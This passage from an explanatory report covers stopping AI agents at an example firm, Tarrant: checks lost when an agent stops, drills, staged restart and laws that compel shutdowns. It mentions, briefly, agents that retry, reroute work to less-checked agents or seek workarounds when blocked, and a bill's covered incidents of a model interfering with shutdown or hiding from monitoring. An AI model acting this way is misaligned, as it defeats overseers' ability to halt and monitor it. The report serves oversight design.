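### What else fails when an agent stops

A stop can remove something that other systems rely on. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which the lead locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

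Stopping one of Tarrant's agents can also remove a safeguard. Suppose the reading agent also flags invoices whose bank details have changed. If Owen stops it, the flags stop too, and Ruth may assume that no details have changed. An attacker could trigger a false alarm about the agent to disable this check. The registry should therefore list the checks each agent performs, and stopping an agent that performs one should automatically tighten another control. For example, the payment service could hold every payment to a recently changed account until the check is running again.

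A stop may also leave work half done. Suppose Owen stops the approving agent at the end of the quarter, after it has approved 140 of 300 payments. Ruth pays the most urgent of the remaining 160 by hand. If she doesn't mark those invoices as paid, the restored agent may approve them again, and the payment service may not catch the duplicates because it relies on the record to check which invoices have been paid.

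Other agents may make the disruption worse by retrying. Suppose the drafting agent asks for approval four times before giving up, and the orchestrating agent then restarts the whole job up to three times. Four runs of four requests make up to 16 requests for each payment, or 2,560 for the remaining 160. The extra requests could slow down the payment service and make useful log entries harder to find. Perez also warns that an agent's program may switch to another tool or send the task through a different channel, so the orchestrating agent might hand the work to an agent with fewer checks.

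The payment service should therefore return an immediate, specific error that marks the approver as stopped, forbids retries and sends the job back to Ruth. An unexplained delay is worse. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track, although the alarm had worked as designed. Agents that get no answer may also start looking for a workaround.

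### What a drill should measure

Having a clear rule doesn't mean that people will follow it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. A drill should therefore test the people who decide as well as the switch. Tarrant could measure:

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the order | The person on call hesitates or can't log in |
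| Time from the order to the last action, in each system | One system receives the order late |
| Copies, schedules and queued jobs found afterwards | The registry is incomplete |
| Forged or unauthorised orders that succeed | A chat message or the wrong employee can stop an agent |
| Retries and failures among other agents | Nobody knew that they depended on this one |
| Time until staff can do essential work by hand | The manual procedure is out of date |
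| Jobs lost or repeated after the restart | Nobody matched the agent's work with the manual work |

The first drill should use a copy of the system. Later drills can use a real agent that does low-risk work, at a time the staff don't expect. Some drills should use a false alarm, to see whether the person on call chooses a pause instead of revocation.

Tarrant also has to fix any problems found in the drill. Ten years after the 2013 evacuation, passengers left another Underground train in much the same way, and investigators said the failure to apply the earlier lessons may have been an underlying factor.

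### Bringing an agent back

If the alarm was false and Owen only paused the agent, one trained person should be able to release it after checking logs that the agent can't edit. A company with five false alarms a day couldn't hold a full review for each. If every pause led to a week of paperwork, staff would stop pausing agents.

An agent that did go rogue needs a stricter process:

1. An investigator finds the cause, using the preserved evidence.
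2. Owen fixes it and rebuilds the agent from its approved instructions.
3. Someone else tests the repaired agent on a copy of the system, using both ordinary work and the input that caused the trouble.
4. Ruth lists the jobs that the agent finished, the ones she did by hand and the ones still waiting.
5. Owen and the auditor sign the approval, and the agent returns as a new generation, while the fence against the old one stays in place.
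6. The agent gets its permissions back in stages. The approving agent might first only recommend decisions, then approve small payments, and then return to its old limit.

Anthropic did something similar after the US government's order in June 2026 led it to withdraw two models. It trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order, and restored access in stages.

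If the investigator can't find a cause, Tarrant shouldn't treat a week without further trouble as proof that the agent is safe, because the trigger may not have come up again. Tarrant could bring the agent back with permanently narrower permissions, or replace it.

### Who can compel a stop in law

Inside the company, Tarrant decides who may stop its agents. The law adds little so far. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Three of these cover stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

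The EU's AI Act makes companies mainly responsible for stopping AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. The deployer, the company using the system, must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities can order a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, and a recall can include disabling it, but they have no power over the stop button itself. The Act doesn't settle who inside a company may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what follows if the halt was a mistake.

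These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The law firm VdA gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these duties, but one that pays for valves probably wouldn't.

No AI-specific law in the United States lets the government stop a running system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change that for the largest systems. It covers those whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to:

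- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a covered incident, in proportion to how serious and immediate it was. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this independently. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

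The bill makes a stop much easier to order than to overturn. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. This imbalance is sensible in an emergency, but Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. Perez wants emergency orders to include reasons and what the company must do to restart, and to expire unless the government renews them on fresh evidence.

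A broad stop can cause harm that continues after it ends. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court objected that the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu, its sponsor, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill probably would not have covered that intrusion, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband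 Breakfast notes that the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Tarrant is far too small for the bill to cover, but an order against its model provider could stop all five of Tarrant's agents at the same time. Signed orders and careful permissions inside Tarrant wouldn't prevent that. To keep working, Tarrant would need a second model it had already tested, or people who still know how to pay a supplier by hand.

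### When an agent's legal authority ends

Revoking the buying agent's credentials stops it from using Tarrant's systems, but Tarrant may still have to honour an order the agent has already placed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

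Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would record each agent in a register and link it to an identified person or company. A legal instrument cryptographically tied to the agent would set out its authority, and software would check each action against that instrument while the agent runs. They call revocation a "legal kill switch" because it would end the agent's authority. In principle, an order the buying agent placed after revocation would lack Tarrant's authority, even if Kessel's computer accepted it.

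But Kessel may not have known about the revocation. Suppose Owen revokes the buying agent at 10:00, and at 10:05 Kessel accepts an order that looks like the previous fifty and starts cutting valves to Tarrant's measurements. Under the doctrine of apparent authority in England and the United States, a business that lets someone appear to act for it can remain bound after withdrawing their authority, if the other side relied on that appearance reasonably and in good faith. How far this extends to software agents is unsettled, but companies can't count on escaping responsibility. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

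AULA can't remove this problem by itself. Blycha and colleagues say its limits include liability under existing common law and parties outside the framework. A supplier that never agreed to check the register can hardly lose its rights because of an entry in it.

Tarrant and Kessel's contract could make an order binding only if the register shows that the agent's authority is live when Kessel accepts the order. Kessel would then bear the loss if it didn't check, and Tarrant would bear it if it was slow to record the revocation. The contract would also have to cover outages of the register. During an outage, Kessel could reasonably go ahead with a £40 order and Tarrant could accept the risk, but Kessel should wait or phone Ruth if the order is for £18,400 of custom valves.
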